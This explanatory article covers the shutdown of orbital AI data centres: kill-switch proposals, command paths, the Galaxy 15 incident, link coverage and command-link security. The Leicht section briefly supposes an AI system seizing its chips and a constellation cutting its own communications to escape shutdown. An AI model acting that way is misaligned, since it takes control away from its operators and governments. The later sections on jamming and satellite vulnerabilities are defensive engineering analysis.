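# Shutting down and disposing of AI computers that nobody can reach

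## AI computers in orbit and what shutting one down means

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, whose main job is computing, usually for artificial intelligence (AI). As of December 2026, a few small ones are in orbit, and companies in the United States and China plan much larger ones. The appeal is that a solar panel in the right orbit produces power almost without interruption, and the operator needs neither a grid connection nor local approval.

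Those advantages also remove the usual ways of stopping a computer. Someone can cut the power to a data centre on the ground, or go in and switch the machines off by hand. A satellite makes its own power, and nobody can visit it. Operators have to signal it to stop, or engineers have to design it before launch to shut itself down. If neither works, people on the ground can only attack it or wait for it to break down.

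### Orbit, bus, payload and command link

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 kilometres above the surface. A satellite at 500 or 600 kilometres circles the planet roughly every 95 minutes, so a single ground station has it in view for only minutes at a time. Longer contact requires many stations, or other satellites to relay messages. For computing, most designers favour a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night, because it keeps a satellite's panels in sunlight nearly all the time. Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) explains that a satellite in this orbit crosses the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening.

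Engineers divide a satellite into a bus and a payload. The bus flies, powers and commands the satellite, and the payload, here the AI chips, does the paid work. The bus is a large part of the satellite. *Orbital Data Centers* (Slava Turyshev, 2026), a cost and engineering model from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists solar panels, batteries, radiators, thrusters, communications terminals and flight electronics among the equipment that must be launched with the chips.

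Operators send instructions to the satellite over the command link, a radio or laser path. The satellite sends back telemetry, which includes voltages, temperatures and which units are on. In a shutdown, telemetry matters about as much as the command, because nobody can go and check whether the chips have stopped.

### Leicht's case for a kill switch

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in the essay *Escape Velocity* (August 2026) that governments should insist on a kill switch, a way to turn the system off remotely, before companies launch AI chips in large numbers. He describes data centres as one of the few parts of the AI industry that governments can still physically seize. They stay in one place, and in an emergency the state can send in troops or shut down the power station.

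American companies that launch AI chips into orbit from American sites would remain under American authority, but officials could not physically reach the chips to enforce it. Leicht imagines a laboratory that believes it is close to superintelligence and stops answering the government, or an AI system that takes control of the chips it runs on and stops answering anyone. In either case, officials would have to choose between shooting down an American company's satellites and hoping that the company would still obey court orders. He thinks seizing the ground stations would not help for long, since an operator with a backup site could continue from there.

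So Leicht wants governments to have an "ironclad remote oversight and kill switch system" in place first. He adds a dead-man switch for the most cautious reader. It turns a system off unless the system keeps receiving permission to run, so a constellation could not escape shutdown by cutting its own communications. He thinks a law passed afterwards, such as the AI Kill Switch Act that members of Congress have proposed, could not make up for satellites that nobody can reach. He also worries about how much power comes with fine control over everyone's orbital computers, and he does not want governments to improvise that control in a crisis and leave it with an unconstrained executive.

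Leicht admits that the premise is shaky. Launch still costs too much, cooling and fast networking look difficult, and he calls maintenance "near-impossible". He assumes for the sake of argument that the industry solves these problems, and warns that anyone who fully commits to his advice will probably look silly in a decade. This doubt weakens his argument about timing less than one might expect. If a shutdown depends on a circuit inside the satellite, the circuit must be there at launch, and designers fix the chips and power systems well before then. A bigger gap is that Leicht never specifies what condition the satellite should be in after shutdown.

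### What is in orbit and what is only planned

The hardware in orbit so far is small. In late 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia H100, a chip common in ground data centres. Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* described it as a prelude to a five-gigawatt facility by 2035. Via Satellite's *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* reported the company's new funding in August 2026, and Leicht gives its newer target as 88,000 satellites and 20 gigawatts. Cristian Dina's *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (2026) identified a more immediate problem, booking launches once SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket retires in 2028.

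Google followed on 1 October 2026 by launching the first prototype of Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in orbit. The satellite is about the size of a fridge (KACU, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026). It has four of Google's own AI chips and about a kilowatt of solar power (Hugo Rojas, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026), while one modern rack of AI chips on the ground draws about 120 kilowatts. Google plans to run a small language model for 15 minutes at a time, because the satellite cannot shed heat fast enough for longer runs. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test". Google intends to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them, and has not committed to anything beyond prototypes.

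China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had twelve working satellites by May 2026 and had run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by the research organisation Forethought. Scientific American also mentions Chinese launches for a constellation called Xingshidai, which may include some of the same satellites.

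SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that assigns radio frequencies to commercial satellites, for authority to operate up to one million computing satellites (FCC, 2026). The FCC noted that lasers between satellites would carry most of the traffic. The agency approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026 and judged it consistent with FCC rules on orbital debris. According to David Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026), the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and fly at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres.

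Smith sets out the deadlines attached to the approval. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the total by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The first deadline is easy, but the second means 100,000 satellites if SpaceX keeps to the full million, close to ten times the number in Starlink, its existing internet constellation. The FCC sets such dates to keep companies from holding frequencies that others could use, so they are poor evidence of when Starmind will exist. Smith counts nine companies with orbital data centre plans on a list kept by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group. Five are American, and only SpaceX has its approval so far.

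On 1 December 2026, the chip maker Nvidia presented a computing platform for space that it had worked on with SpaceX, according to Via Satellite's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (2026).

### How much AI computing could move

A Forethought study finds that whether computing is cheaper in orbit than on the ground depends mostly on the price of launch. It estimates that one gigawatt of computing over five years would cost between $37 billion and $43 billion on the ground, depending on the option. In orbit, it would cost $48 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. Forethought puts the present launch price at around $1,500 per kilogram, so the case for orbit depends on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, flying repeatedly with little repair between flights.

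Leaving aside the possibility that AI transforms the economy first, Forethought expects orbit to hold no meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. It finds it credible that much or even most new capacity will go into orbit over the 2030s. In its slow scenario, about 1,095 launches during 2031 put about 4 gigawatts into orbit, compared with the perhaps 100 gigawatts that forecasters expect on the ground by 2030. In its fast scenario, orbit has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which requires more than 10,000 launches in a year. American regulators had approved 145 Starship launches a year when Forethought wrote, so the fast scenario is best read as an upper limit on what factories could produce if nothing else held them back.

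Turyshev's estimate is less favorable to orbital computing. He divides the cost of ground infrastructure, $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing, by the roughly 40 kilograms of satellite needed for each kilowatt. That leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. The public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount. His launch price is more than double Forethought's, which partly explains why he is more pessimistic, but both calculations depend on launch prices falling steeply.

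Other objections concern what the computers could do once in orbit. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Kees van Berkel (2026) compared a gigawatt of computing on satellites with a gigawatt on the ground. He concluded that inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, may be feasible in low orbit, but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive. Training needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and laser links carry far less data than the cables in a building. Forethought broadly agrees, and also expects around 9 per cent of the chips to fail each year with nobody to replace them, so that a satellite loses over a third of its computing power in five years.

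The two camps disagree more sharply about heat. In ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Becker called the million-satellite plan "a fantasy", partly because a vacuum traps heat like a thermos and the radiators needed to shed it would be expensive. Forethought estimates that cooling would make up only 2 to 5 per cent of total cost, but this assumes radiators that nobody has yet flown at the necessary scale. Suncatcher's fifteen-minute runs lend Becker some support, but they come from one small test satellite and cannot show how well a purpose-built design would perform.

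Shutdown would be a large undertaking even in the slow scenario. Turyshev equates a gigawatt with 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, so 4 gigawatts would take 40,000. Inference requests are independent of one another, so most of those satellites could keep working after others had stopped.

### Four end states

"Shut down" can describe four different conditions of a satellite, so an order that doesn't specify one may leave the satellite in the wrong condition.

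| End state | What it means | What may still be going on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing stopped | The AI chips do no work | The bus flies, transmits and takes commands, and could start the chips again |
| Transmissions stopped | No radio or laser signal leaves the satellite | The panels make power, and the chips may be running |
| Power and stored energy gone | Panels and batteries feed nothing, and the tanks hold no fuel or pressure | The dead satellite keeps circling |
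| Out of orbit | The satellite has re-entered the atmosphere | Pieces may reach the ground |

Suncatcher's AI chips can stop computing without the satellite going silent. The chips are idle between fifteen-minute runs, but the satellite's bus still has to point the panels, shed heat and stay in contact with the ground.

A satellite that has gone silent may still have power. NASA lost contact with its research satellite IMAGE in December 2005 and eventually declared the mission over. In January 2018 Scott Tilley, an amateur who tracks satellites by radio, picked up its signal. IMAGE still had solar power, and its transmitter had come back on without any command from NASA.

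Sputnik 1 is the oldest and clearest case of an object losing power while still in orbit. It had batteries but no solar panels. The batteries ran out about three weeks after its launch in October 1957, and the satellite stayed in orbit until early January 1958.

The right end state depends on the danger. If the fear is that an AI system in orbit is attacking computers on the ground, ending its transmissions would cut it off, even if its chips kept running. That would not help in Leicht's scenario, in which a constellation cuts its own communications and keeps computing. A collision risk ends only when the satellite leaves orbit. The order of steps also matters. An operator who drains the batteries and propellant tanks first can no longer steer the satellite down, and one who turns off the transmitter first gets no telemetry to confirm that the other steps worked.

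### Why the seabed is different

Computers also run without staff on Earth. For Project Natick, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel vessel on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Nobody could go in to repair a server, so the company left failed machines in place, much as satellite operators would.

Stopping that vessel would nonetheless have been simple. Its electricity and data came through a cable from the shore, and anyone with access to the landward end could have cut both. The computing and the transmissions would then have ended together. No software on board could have prevented this, and there was no solar panel to restart them. Microsoft could also retrieve the vessel, and did so in the summer of 2020. The vessel was easy to shut down because it depended on the cable, and being underwater had little to do with it. An undersea data centre with its own tidal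 turbine and batteries would be harder to visit than a building and could keep running after someone on shore had cut the cable.

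## How an off command reaches a satellite and takes effect

An off command starts at a control centre, where an operator selects it and software packs it into a standard message. Most of the formats come from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a forum where the major space agencies agree on common protocols. The message travels over ordinary networks to a ground station, which transmits it to the satellite directly or through a relay satellite. On board, a receiver turns the signal into bits. A decoder checks that the message is intact and comes from an authorised sender, then routes it onward. Finally, a switch opens and cuts the current to the AI chips. Sensors measure the drop in current, and the satellite reports it in its telemetry.

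Any of these steps can fail, and satellite engineers have a usual backup for each.

| Step | What can fail | Usual backup |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre | Power cut, network outage, staff locked out | A second control centre elsewhere |
| Ground station | Antenna fault, bad weather, satellite below the horizon | Other stations, or a relay satellite |
| Antenna and receiver | Satellite faces the wrong way, receiver dies, other signals drown out the command | Two receivers on separate wide-beam antennas |
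| Decoder | Electronics lock up | A second decoder that both receivers can use |
| Flight computer | Software hangs | A hardware command that bypasses it, or a restart into safe mode |
| Power switch | Contacts stick closed | Another switch further up the supply line |
| Telemetry | Sensor or transmitter fails | A second, independent measurement |

ECSS (2025), the body that sets European standards for space engineering, has made many of these backups formal requirements. These requirements bind a project only if the customer writes them into the contract, and an American company need not follow them, but they are a good guide to what careful engineers expect.

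The standard requires at least two receivers on different antennas to stay on throughout the mission, and operators must be able to command the satellite at any time, in every mode. Designers usually meet this requirement with several wide-beam antennas that together cover every direction. These antennas carry little data, but an off command needs very little. They still work when the satellite is tumbling and cannot point a dish at the Earth. Each receiver connects to both decoders, so the satellite can still take commands after losing one receiver and one decoder.

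Safe mode is the general fallback. ECSS defines it as a state in which the satellite can stay safe without help for much longer than people on the ground need to react, with communications open throughout. The satellite can enter it automatically or on command. Many satellites also have a list of non-essential equipment to turn off when power runs short, and AI chips would be an obvious choice. These measures are meant to help the satellite recover. If no command arrives for a set period, the standard calls for the satellite to start repairing its own communications, for example by reconfiguring its radio equipment, but that requirement does not include turning off the payload.

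### Commands that bypass the software

Most commands pass through the flight computer, whose software reads each message, checks it and carries out the steps it calls for. This allows one command to reconfigure a whole instrument, and the computer can also store commands and release them hours later. But when the software hangs, a command can arrive intact and have no effect.

Engineers therefore keep a second path, the hardware command. Fixed circuits decode it and act directly on a switch, without onboard software. In the European scheme, the decoder passes the message to a command pulse distribution unit, which sends an electrical pulse down a particular wire. The pulse flips a relay, and a latching relay then stays in its new position without power. The circuits can be small. A ready-made design from ESA, the European Space Agency, combines the decoder and pulse unit in about 6,000 of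 the basic logic blocks in a programmable chip.

ECSS requires a hardware path and two independent sets of circuits for what it calls essential telecommands. Its examples are turning a processor on or off, resetting it, enabling or disabling the timer that restarts a hung computer, and turning a transmitter on or off. An operator needs these commands to regain control of a satellite whose computer has crashed. Switching the payload's power is not among these examples. The standard also requires that the ground be able to command every device individually, but a note allows those commands to travel over the satellite's ordinary data connections. A satellite could therefore meet the standard even if the switch for its AI chips depended on working software. Anyone who wants a dependable off command for an orbital data centre would have to explicitly require a hardware path for that switch.

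Other requirements conflict more directly with a kill switch. No command may permanently end the satellite's ability to receive commands. Mission-critical power controls may switch to a backup supply but may never switch off. Functions that could permanently damage the mission need two separate commands, one to arm and one to execute. These rules make sense when the worst fear is losing an expensive satellite by mistake. A designer can reconcile them with a shutdown by cutting power only to the chips and keeping the bus powered, which also preserves the telemetry needed to confirm the result.

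Operators confirm the two kinds of command differently. Flight software can send a receipt when it accepts an instruction, but a relay cannot, so ECSS exempts pure hardware commands from that receipt and has operators look for the effect instead. Every unit that draws power must have a current sensor, and its power status must be available under all circumstances. The satellite must also be able to send basic data on its computer, main power switches and radio when its application software is not running. With AI chips, the effect should be obvious. On a 100-kilowatt satellite, the size Turyshev uses in his model, the current would drop sharply at once and the radiators would cool soon afterwards, giving the operator two separate signs that the chips have stopped.

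If no reply comes, the operator cannot tell whether the command never arrived, arrived but failed, or worked but the reply was lost. The best option is usually to send it again. For this reason, the standard bans commands that toggle a device between on and off, so a repeated "off" command cannot turn the chips back on. It also requires that repeating a command do no lasting harm.

### Galaxy 15

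For almost nine months in 2010, the satellite operator Intelsat could not steer its Galaxy 15 satellite or stop it from transmitting. Galaxy 15, built by Orbital Sciences, relayed television to North America from geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. It stopped responding to commands at 09:48 Universal Time on 5 April, according to the US Geological Survey note *Space Weather Events of April 5, 2010 and the Galaxy 15 satellite* (2010).

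Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands, but almost everything else kept working. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) describes how the satellite still pointed its antennas at the Earth and its panels at the Sun, so its payload carried on as before. Intelsat did not consider the fault very serious at first. It moved a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, into position to take over the customers. But without commands Galaxy 15 could not hold its place at 133 degrees west, and it began to drift east past other satellites that used the same frequencies. The Space Review compared it to an open microphone, because it relayed whatever reached its receivers and could rebroadcast signals meant for its neighbours.

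Intelsat sent Galaxy 15 between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to manoeuvre or turn off its payload, without success. On 3 May it transmitted stronger signals for about half an hour, intended to make the power system malfunction and force the payload to shut down, but this also failed, as Space.com's *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails* (2010) reported. Intelsat could not keep trying because Galaxy 15 was approaching AMC-11, a satellite belonging to the rival operator SES, and signals that strong could endanger other spacecraft.

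Intelsat then had to wait for the satellite to lose power. Galaxy 15 held its orientation with spinning wheels, which slowly speed up until they reach their limit. The satellite would then turn away from the Earth, its solar panels would no longer face the Sun, and its battery would run down. Intelsat expected this in late July or August, but it still had not happened in October. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010) reported the explanation that time in the Earth's shadow had slowed the process.

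Meanwhile, other operators rerouted signals and moved satellites as Galaxy 15 passed. Clark (2010), in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*, wrote that the operators reported no significant disruption. This was nearly true, though the Secure World Foundation (2011) recorded a brief outage on 6 December in a satellite feed to the US National Weather Service. The Federal Aviation Administration also lost a navigation service for aircraft in Alaska, because the satellite carrying it had drifted too far away.

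The battery ran out on 23 December, 262 days after the failure. The command unit then reset, as designed, and the satellite soon began accepting commands again. Intelsat said in a statement in SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* that engineers had put the satellite in safe mode and that it was no longer at risk of interfering with anyone.

In January 2011 Intelsat blamed the fault on a static discharge that had upset the satellite's software. It ruled out broken hardware because a reset had fixed the problem. It also ruled out the Sun as a cause, although USGS had thought a magnetic storm probably made the charge build up. Under both explanations, the fault was in the equipment that processed commands, so a hardware command to the payload would not have helped if it had to pass through the same unit.

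Space.com's *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (2011) described three software patches made after Intelsat first lost contact with Galaxy 15. Their main aims were to keep the satellite responsive after another discharge, and to shut down the payload automatically if certain commands did not arrive for 21 days. Both were tested in August 2022, when Intelsat lost contact with Galaxy 15 again. The patches failed to keep the satellite responsive. Intelsat briefly regained command on 14 August "via an alternative path", but the next day's commands did not get through. Advanced Television's *Intelsat’s Galaxy 15 goes rogue* (2022) quoted this account from Intelsat's letter to the FCC.

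Galaxy 15's automatic shutdown probably worked. Intelsat had warned the FCC that the payload would turn itself off on 31 August unless a command arrived, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). A Via Satellite report (2022) attributed the shutdown to Intelsat's engineers, while Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) attributed it to the timer. The payload stopped transmitting on 31 August, exactly 21 days after the first loss of contact, which favours Seradata's version. The rest of the satellite was still drifting and out of control.

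After the second failure, Intelsat and the manufacturer concluded that both of the satellite's baseband electronics units had probably locked up, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022). Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. NASA lists commercial satellites lost in a similar way, among them Galaxy VII, launched in 1992. Each had a main control processor and a spare, and both failed when tiny metal whiskers grew from tin-plated relays and caused short circuits. A second copy of a unit protects well against random breakdowns but much less against a flaw that both copies share, so an important off command needs a backup of a different design.

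Only a loss of power worked in 2010, but it caused a restart. On an orbital data centre, the outcome would depend on what the chips do when power returns. ECSS requires equipment to come back in a known, reproducible state after any power loss. Chips could meet that requirement by always resuming computing or by always staying off.

### How long a ground station has contact

Intelsat could at least send commands to Galaxy 15 around the clock, because a geostationary satellite stays above the same part of the Earth. In low orbit the satellite is usually below the horizon. Take one at 700 kilometres. The time it needs for one orbit is

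T = 2π √(a³/μ),

where a is its distance from the centre of the Earth and μ, which expresses the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². With an Earth radius of 6,378 kilometres, a is 7,078 kilometres and T comes to 5,926 seconds, or about 99 minutes.

To find how much of that time is usable, draw a triangle between the centre of the Earth, the ground station and the satellite. Near the horizon, hills, buildings and the long path through the air spoil the signal, so suppose that contact begins when the satellite is 10 degrees up. The angle at the Earth's centre between station and satellite is then

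λ = arccos [R cos ε / (R + h)] − ε,

where R is the Earth's radius, h the altitude and ε the minimum elevation. For these values λ is about 17.45 degrees. A satellite that passes straight overhead stays in contact from 17.45 degrees on one side of the station to 17.45 degrees on the other, or 34.9 degrees out of the 360 in a full orbit. That takes 34.9/360 × 99 minutes, a little under 10 minutes. An antenna that can work down to 5 degrees gets nearly 12. Passes off to one side are shorter.

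The next pass may be hours away, because the Earth turns almost 25 degrees during each orbit and carries the station away from the satellite's path. If the satellite is in a dawn-to-dusk orbit, a station on the equator would have one or two usable passes around six in the morning and one or two around six in the evening, with a wait of roughly eleven or twelve hours in between. A station near a pole has the satellite in view on nearly every orbit, which cuts the wait to about an hour and a half. An operator with several stations can shorten it further. Commands stored on board can take effect while the satellite is out of contact, which helps with a planned shutdown but not with an emergency.

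A relay removes the wait for the target satellite to come into view of a ground station. The station sends the command to a satellite already in view, which passes it on, directly or through others, to the target. Even a journey halfway around the planet adds less than a tenth of a second of travel time at the speed of light, plus some processing at each hop. However, every relay has its own power supply, computer and software, and all of them must work. Laser links are especially demanding because the beams are narrow and each end has to aim precisely at the other as it moves. A tumbling satellite would lose its laser link just when the operator most needed to reach it. The ECSS requirements offer little guidance on relays because they expressly exclude relay communications.

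### Starmind when the lasers fail

SpaceX told critics of its application that Starmind would rely "nearly exclusively" on its laser links (*Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, 2026). According to the FCC's public notice, these links would connect to Starlink, whose own laser network would bring traffic down to ground stations. An off command would travel the same route in reverse.

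In normal conditions this would work very well for reaching a satellite. The example layout in SpaceX's filing puts about 245,000 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits between 707 and 744 kilometres up, close to the altitude worked through above, in 22 rings of 11,131 satellites each. If SpaceX spaces them evenly, neighbours in a ring would be about four kilometres apart. A ground station beneath the ring would then have roughly a thousand of them in view at once, so it would nearly always have a way into the network.

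The backup is a radio link in the Ka-band, a high-frequency range that many satellite internet services use. Operators would send commands at 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz and receive telemetry at 18.3 to 19.3 gigahertz. SpaceX told the FCC that it would use this link "only temporarily and sporadically", to troubleshoot the lasers on a specific satellite, and only for as long as the repair took. It asked for the frequencies on a non-interference, unprotected basis, which means it must not disturb users with a better claim to the band and cannot complain if they disturb its signals. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the FCC's approval in November 2026 kept that condition. It describes the radio as a way to check a satellite's condition, track it and send commands when its optical links fail.

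If a single satellite's lasers are broken, the operator can reasonably wait until it comes within range of a suitable ground station and send the command by radio. Interference might spoil an attempt, but the message is short and the operator can repeat it. Deliberate jamming would be a more serious problem.

A failure across the laser network would be much harder to handle. A faulty software update could disable the lasers on thousands of satellites at once, or a fault in Starlink could cut Starmind off from the ground while its own lasers still worked. In either case, the chips would keep their power and all the affected satellites would need the radio backup at the same time. SpaceX told the FCC not to expect this, and its replies to two objections assume that failures will be scattered. When its rival Viasat objected that a million satellites might all use the band together, SpaceX replied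 that this misread the design. It also told astronomers worried about stray emissions that these would not grow with the full size of the constellation, because the radio would operate only where lasers had failed.

Ground equipment would be another limit. Suppose Starmind has reached the 100,000 satellites due by 2035, and that finding one satellite, sending the command and checking the reply takes one minute. A single antenna running continuously would need 69 days to reach them all, and a hundred antennas would need almost 17 hours. SpaceX could go faster by addressing one command to every satellite in view, and if the satellites did not reply, only the ground stations would be transmitting. The chips might then stop quickly, but nobody would know which ones had stopped until the operator collected telemetry from the satellites.

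The backup radio receiver also has to be ready before anyone needs it. If flight software turns it on only after detecting that the lasers are down, a computer that has hung may never do so. Galaxy 15 stayed powered and pointed at the Sun for months in a similar condition. A receiver that is always on, with a wide-beam antenna and a hardware path to the chips' power switch, would avoid the problem. The FCC's condition would not prevent SpaceX from fitting one, because a radio that only receives cannot interfere with anyone.

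## Keeping the command link secure and open

A receiver that is always on and picks up signals from every direction will also pick up signals from people who have no right to command the satellite. An outsider who could impersonate the operator might switch off chips that customers depend on, or switch on chips that a government had ordered off. For a shutdown, it is just as serious if someone keeps the operator's genuine command from taking effect.

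Encryption hides the content of a command, and authentication lets the satellite check who sent it and reject impostors. Neither helps when a jammer overpowers the command with a stronger signal, or when intruders take over the control centre and use the operator's own keys. Strict checks can also lock out the owner if the satellite rejects a genuine command as doubtful.

### How a satellite recognises its operator

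Operators have historically left command links unencrypted, according to CSIS's *The Satellite Encryption Gap*, an article from a Washington think tank. Some companies trusted that outsiders would never learn their message formats, which *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform* calls a mistake. In 2015 CCSDS published a common method called the Space Data Link Security protocol. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), a guide to the standard, describes a basic set-up for commands:

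1. Before launch, engineers load the same secret 256-bit key into the satellite and the control centre.
2. The control centre adds a header to each command. The header contains an index number, which tells the satellite which key to use, and a counter that rises by one each time.
3. An algorithm combines the key, the command and the header into a 128-bit message authentication code, which the control centre attaches.
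4. The satellite repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the sender used another key, or if anything in the protected message changed on the way, the codes will not match and the satellite discards the command.
5. The satellite checks the counter. If the number is acceptable, the satellite stores it and carries out the command.

Without the counter, an eavesdropper could record a genuine "on" command and transmit it again after the operator had shut the chips down. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), a draft of the standard itself, gives the rule. If s is the last number the satellite accepted and W is a margin called the window, the satellite accepts a new number r only when

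s < r ≤ s + 1 + W.

The lower limit blocks old commands. The upper limit leaves room for a few that got lost on the way.

An attacker cannot realistically guess the code, because it has 2¹²⁸ possible values (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) and trying them all at a million a second would take about 10²⁵ years. CCSDS relies on these odds and deliberately sets no limit on failed attempts. A limit like the one cash machines use to block cards would let an attacker lock the operator out of the satellite just by sending wrong codes.

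Hardware commands go through the same check, so a fault in the security unit could block them along with all other commands. CCSDS treats control of that unit as a vital function and suggests that operators should be able to command and monitor it even when the flight computer is down.

### Changing keys in orbit

A key is more likely to be stolen the longer it stays in use, so operators replace keys by radio. ESA's *Protect OTAR Key Management Service* (2022) defines this "over-the-air rekeying" as updating keys through a channel that is already encrypted. leodos-project's *Module key*, the documentation for one piece of satellite software, distinguishes session keys, which protect everyday messages, from master keys, which protect new session keys during delivery. The control centre encrypts a new session key with a master key and sends it to the satellite. The satellite decrypts and stores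 it, and the operator verifies it, activates it and starts using its index number in command headers. The satellite can then retire and destroy the old key.

This stops a thief who has only a session key, but not one who has the master key. *A Key-Update Mechanism for the Space Data Link Security Protocol* (Hülsing, Lange and Weber, 2026) explains that anyone with the key that protects an update can read the new key inside it. The paper proposes an exchange in which the two ends of the link use public-key cryptography to create a fresh secret that a thief cannot work out from the old keys. CCSDS has begun to standardise this exchange under ESA's lead.

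The recommended version needs a 1,664-byte message to the satellite, a 1,632-byte reply and a 16-byte confirmation. Even at 1,000 bits per second, that takes about 27 seconds, which fits easily into a ten-minute pass. But because the exchange requires a reply, a satellite with a failed transmitter could not complete it, even if it could still obey an off command.

### When a satellite rejects its own operator

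The checks work only while both ends agree on the key and the counter. Suppose a satellite with a window of 20 last accepted command 500, then turns its antenna away for a while. The operator sends 30 "off" commands and none arrives. Command 531 then arrives intact, but the satellite rejects it because it is more than 20 ahead of the last command accepted. Repeating an unanswered command is normally the right thing to do, but here it has locked the operator out. Intelsat's 150,000 or more commands to Galaxy 15 would have overrun any narrow window.

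An operator who still has the key could go back to lower numbers and work upwards until the satellite accepts one, if the control software allows it. Telemetry can show which number the satellite expects, but a tumbling satellite may not be sending any. Damaged keys are a harder problem, because if radiation or a malfunction corrupts the memory that holds them, the satellite will reject everything operators send using their intact copy.

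CCSDS recommends a recovery key with its own counter for these emergencies. Operators should never use the key for routine work, and they should store it in memory that survives a power cut and can't be erased. CCSDS also advises making the key impossible to replace or revoke, so anyone who stole it could use it for the rest of the satellite's life. The guide doesn't name any satellites lost because of mismatched keys or counters, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

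Some projects ask for a cruder fallback, a "clear mode" in which the satellite accepts commands without a security check. CCSDS advises against it but concedes that operators of a civilian mission may worry more about losing contact than about an intruder. Operators of an orbital data centre have reason to worry about both. If their satellites entered clear mode whenever valid commands stopped arriving, an attacker could block the operator's commands for long enough to trigger it, and then anyone could command the satellites.

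### Jamming the off command

A jammer can block a command without a key by transmitting enough noise on the command frequency that the satellite's receiver can no longer pick out the command. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from the University of Virginia, notes that several nations are developing jammers to use against satellites. Wide-beam antennas allow a tumbling satellite to receive commands, but they also make jamming easier because they pick up noise from every direction.

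The guide from CCSDS points to spread spectrum as a defence. The transmitter spreads a slow signal over a wide band of frequencies, following a pattern that it shares with the satellite. The receiver uses the pattern to gather the signal back together, while the noise stays spread out. If the jammer is the only important source of noise, the receiver can tolerate a jammer stronger than the command by a factor of

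J/S = B / (R × q),

where B is the width of the band, R is the number of bits per second, and q is how far the energy in each bit must exceed the background noise. Take a command sent at 1,000 bits per second over 10 megahertz, with q equal to 10. The jamming signal can then be 1,000 times as strong as the command when both reach the satellite. An off command can be very short, so the operator could also slow it down. At 10 bits per second, a 1,000-bit command takes 100 seconds and in principle gets through against a jammer 100,000 times as strong.

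Distance between a jammer and the ground station also helps protect the link, because a jammer on the ground can reach a satellite only while the satellite is above the jammer's horizon. A satellite at an altitude of 700 kilometres is visible only from places within about 25.7 degrees of the point directly below it, measured around the Earth's curve. A jammer and a ground station more than about 5,700 kilometres apart therefore never have the same satellite in view at the same time. An operator with stations on several continents would force an attacker to place jammers around the world or in orbit.

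Laser links are harder to jam than radio links because their beams are narrow. Jamming would do little to block a shutdown of Starmind while its lasers worked, but it would become a serious threat if the laser network failed and left only the backup radio.

### How well operators protect their satellites

The best-known evidence on the security of actual satellites comes from *Space Odyssey*, published by Willbold and colleagues in 2023. They obtained the onboard software of three satellites in low orbit: ESTCube-1, a small Estonian satellite; OPS-SAT, which ESA used for experiments; and Flying Laptop, a larger satellite run by the University of Stuttgart. They found 13 vulnerabilities. ESTCube-1 and OPS-SAT each had a command route that did not check who sent the commands. OPS-SAT's flight computer also treated commands from the payload's computer the same as commands from the ground.

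Flying Laptop encrypted its commands but did not authenticate them. An attacker can sometimes alter or replay an encrypted message without being able to read it. CCSDS warns that encryption alone can give "a false sense of security".

Willbold and colleagues also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, whose answers covered 17 satellites. Respondents said that nine of the satellites had measures to keep outsiders from taking control and that three had none. For the other five, they did not know or would not say. Secrecy about the protocol was as common a defence as encryption, with five mentions each. Only two respondents reported penetration testing, in which experts try to break in to find weaknesses. One developer wrote, "We focused on providing a functioning system instead of a secure one".

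The sample is small, and most of the satellites were modest ones outside large constellations, but later work suggests that the weaknesses were not confined to them. *SatBleed* (Planta, Rederlechner, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2026) examined ready-made radio modules that many small satellites use and found severe flaws. By matching these flaws to public telemetry, the researchers inferred that at least 28 missions in orbit were open to hostile takeover, though they did not test this by taking over any of them. The finding shows how one flaw in a shared component can become a common-cause failure across unrelated satellites.

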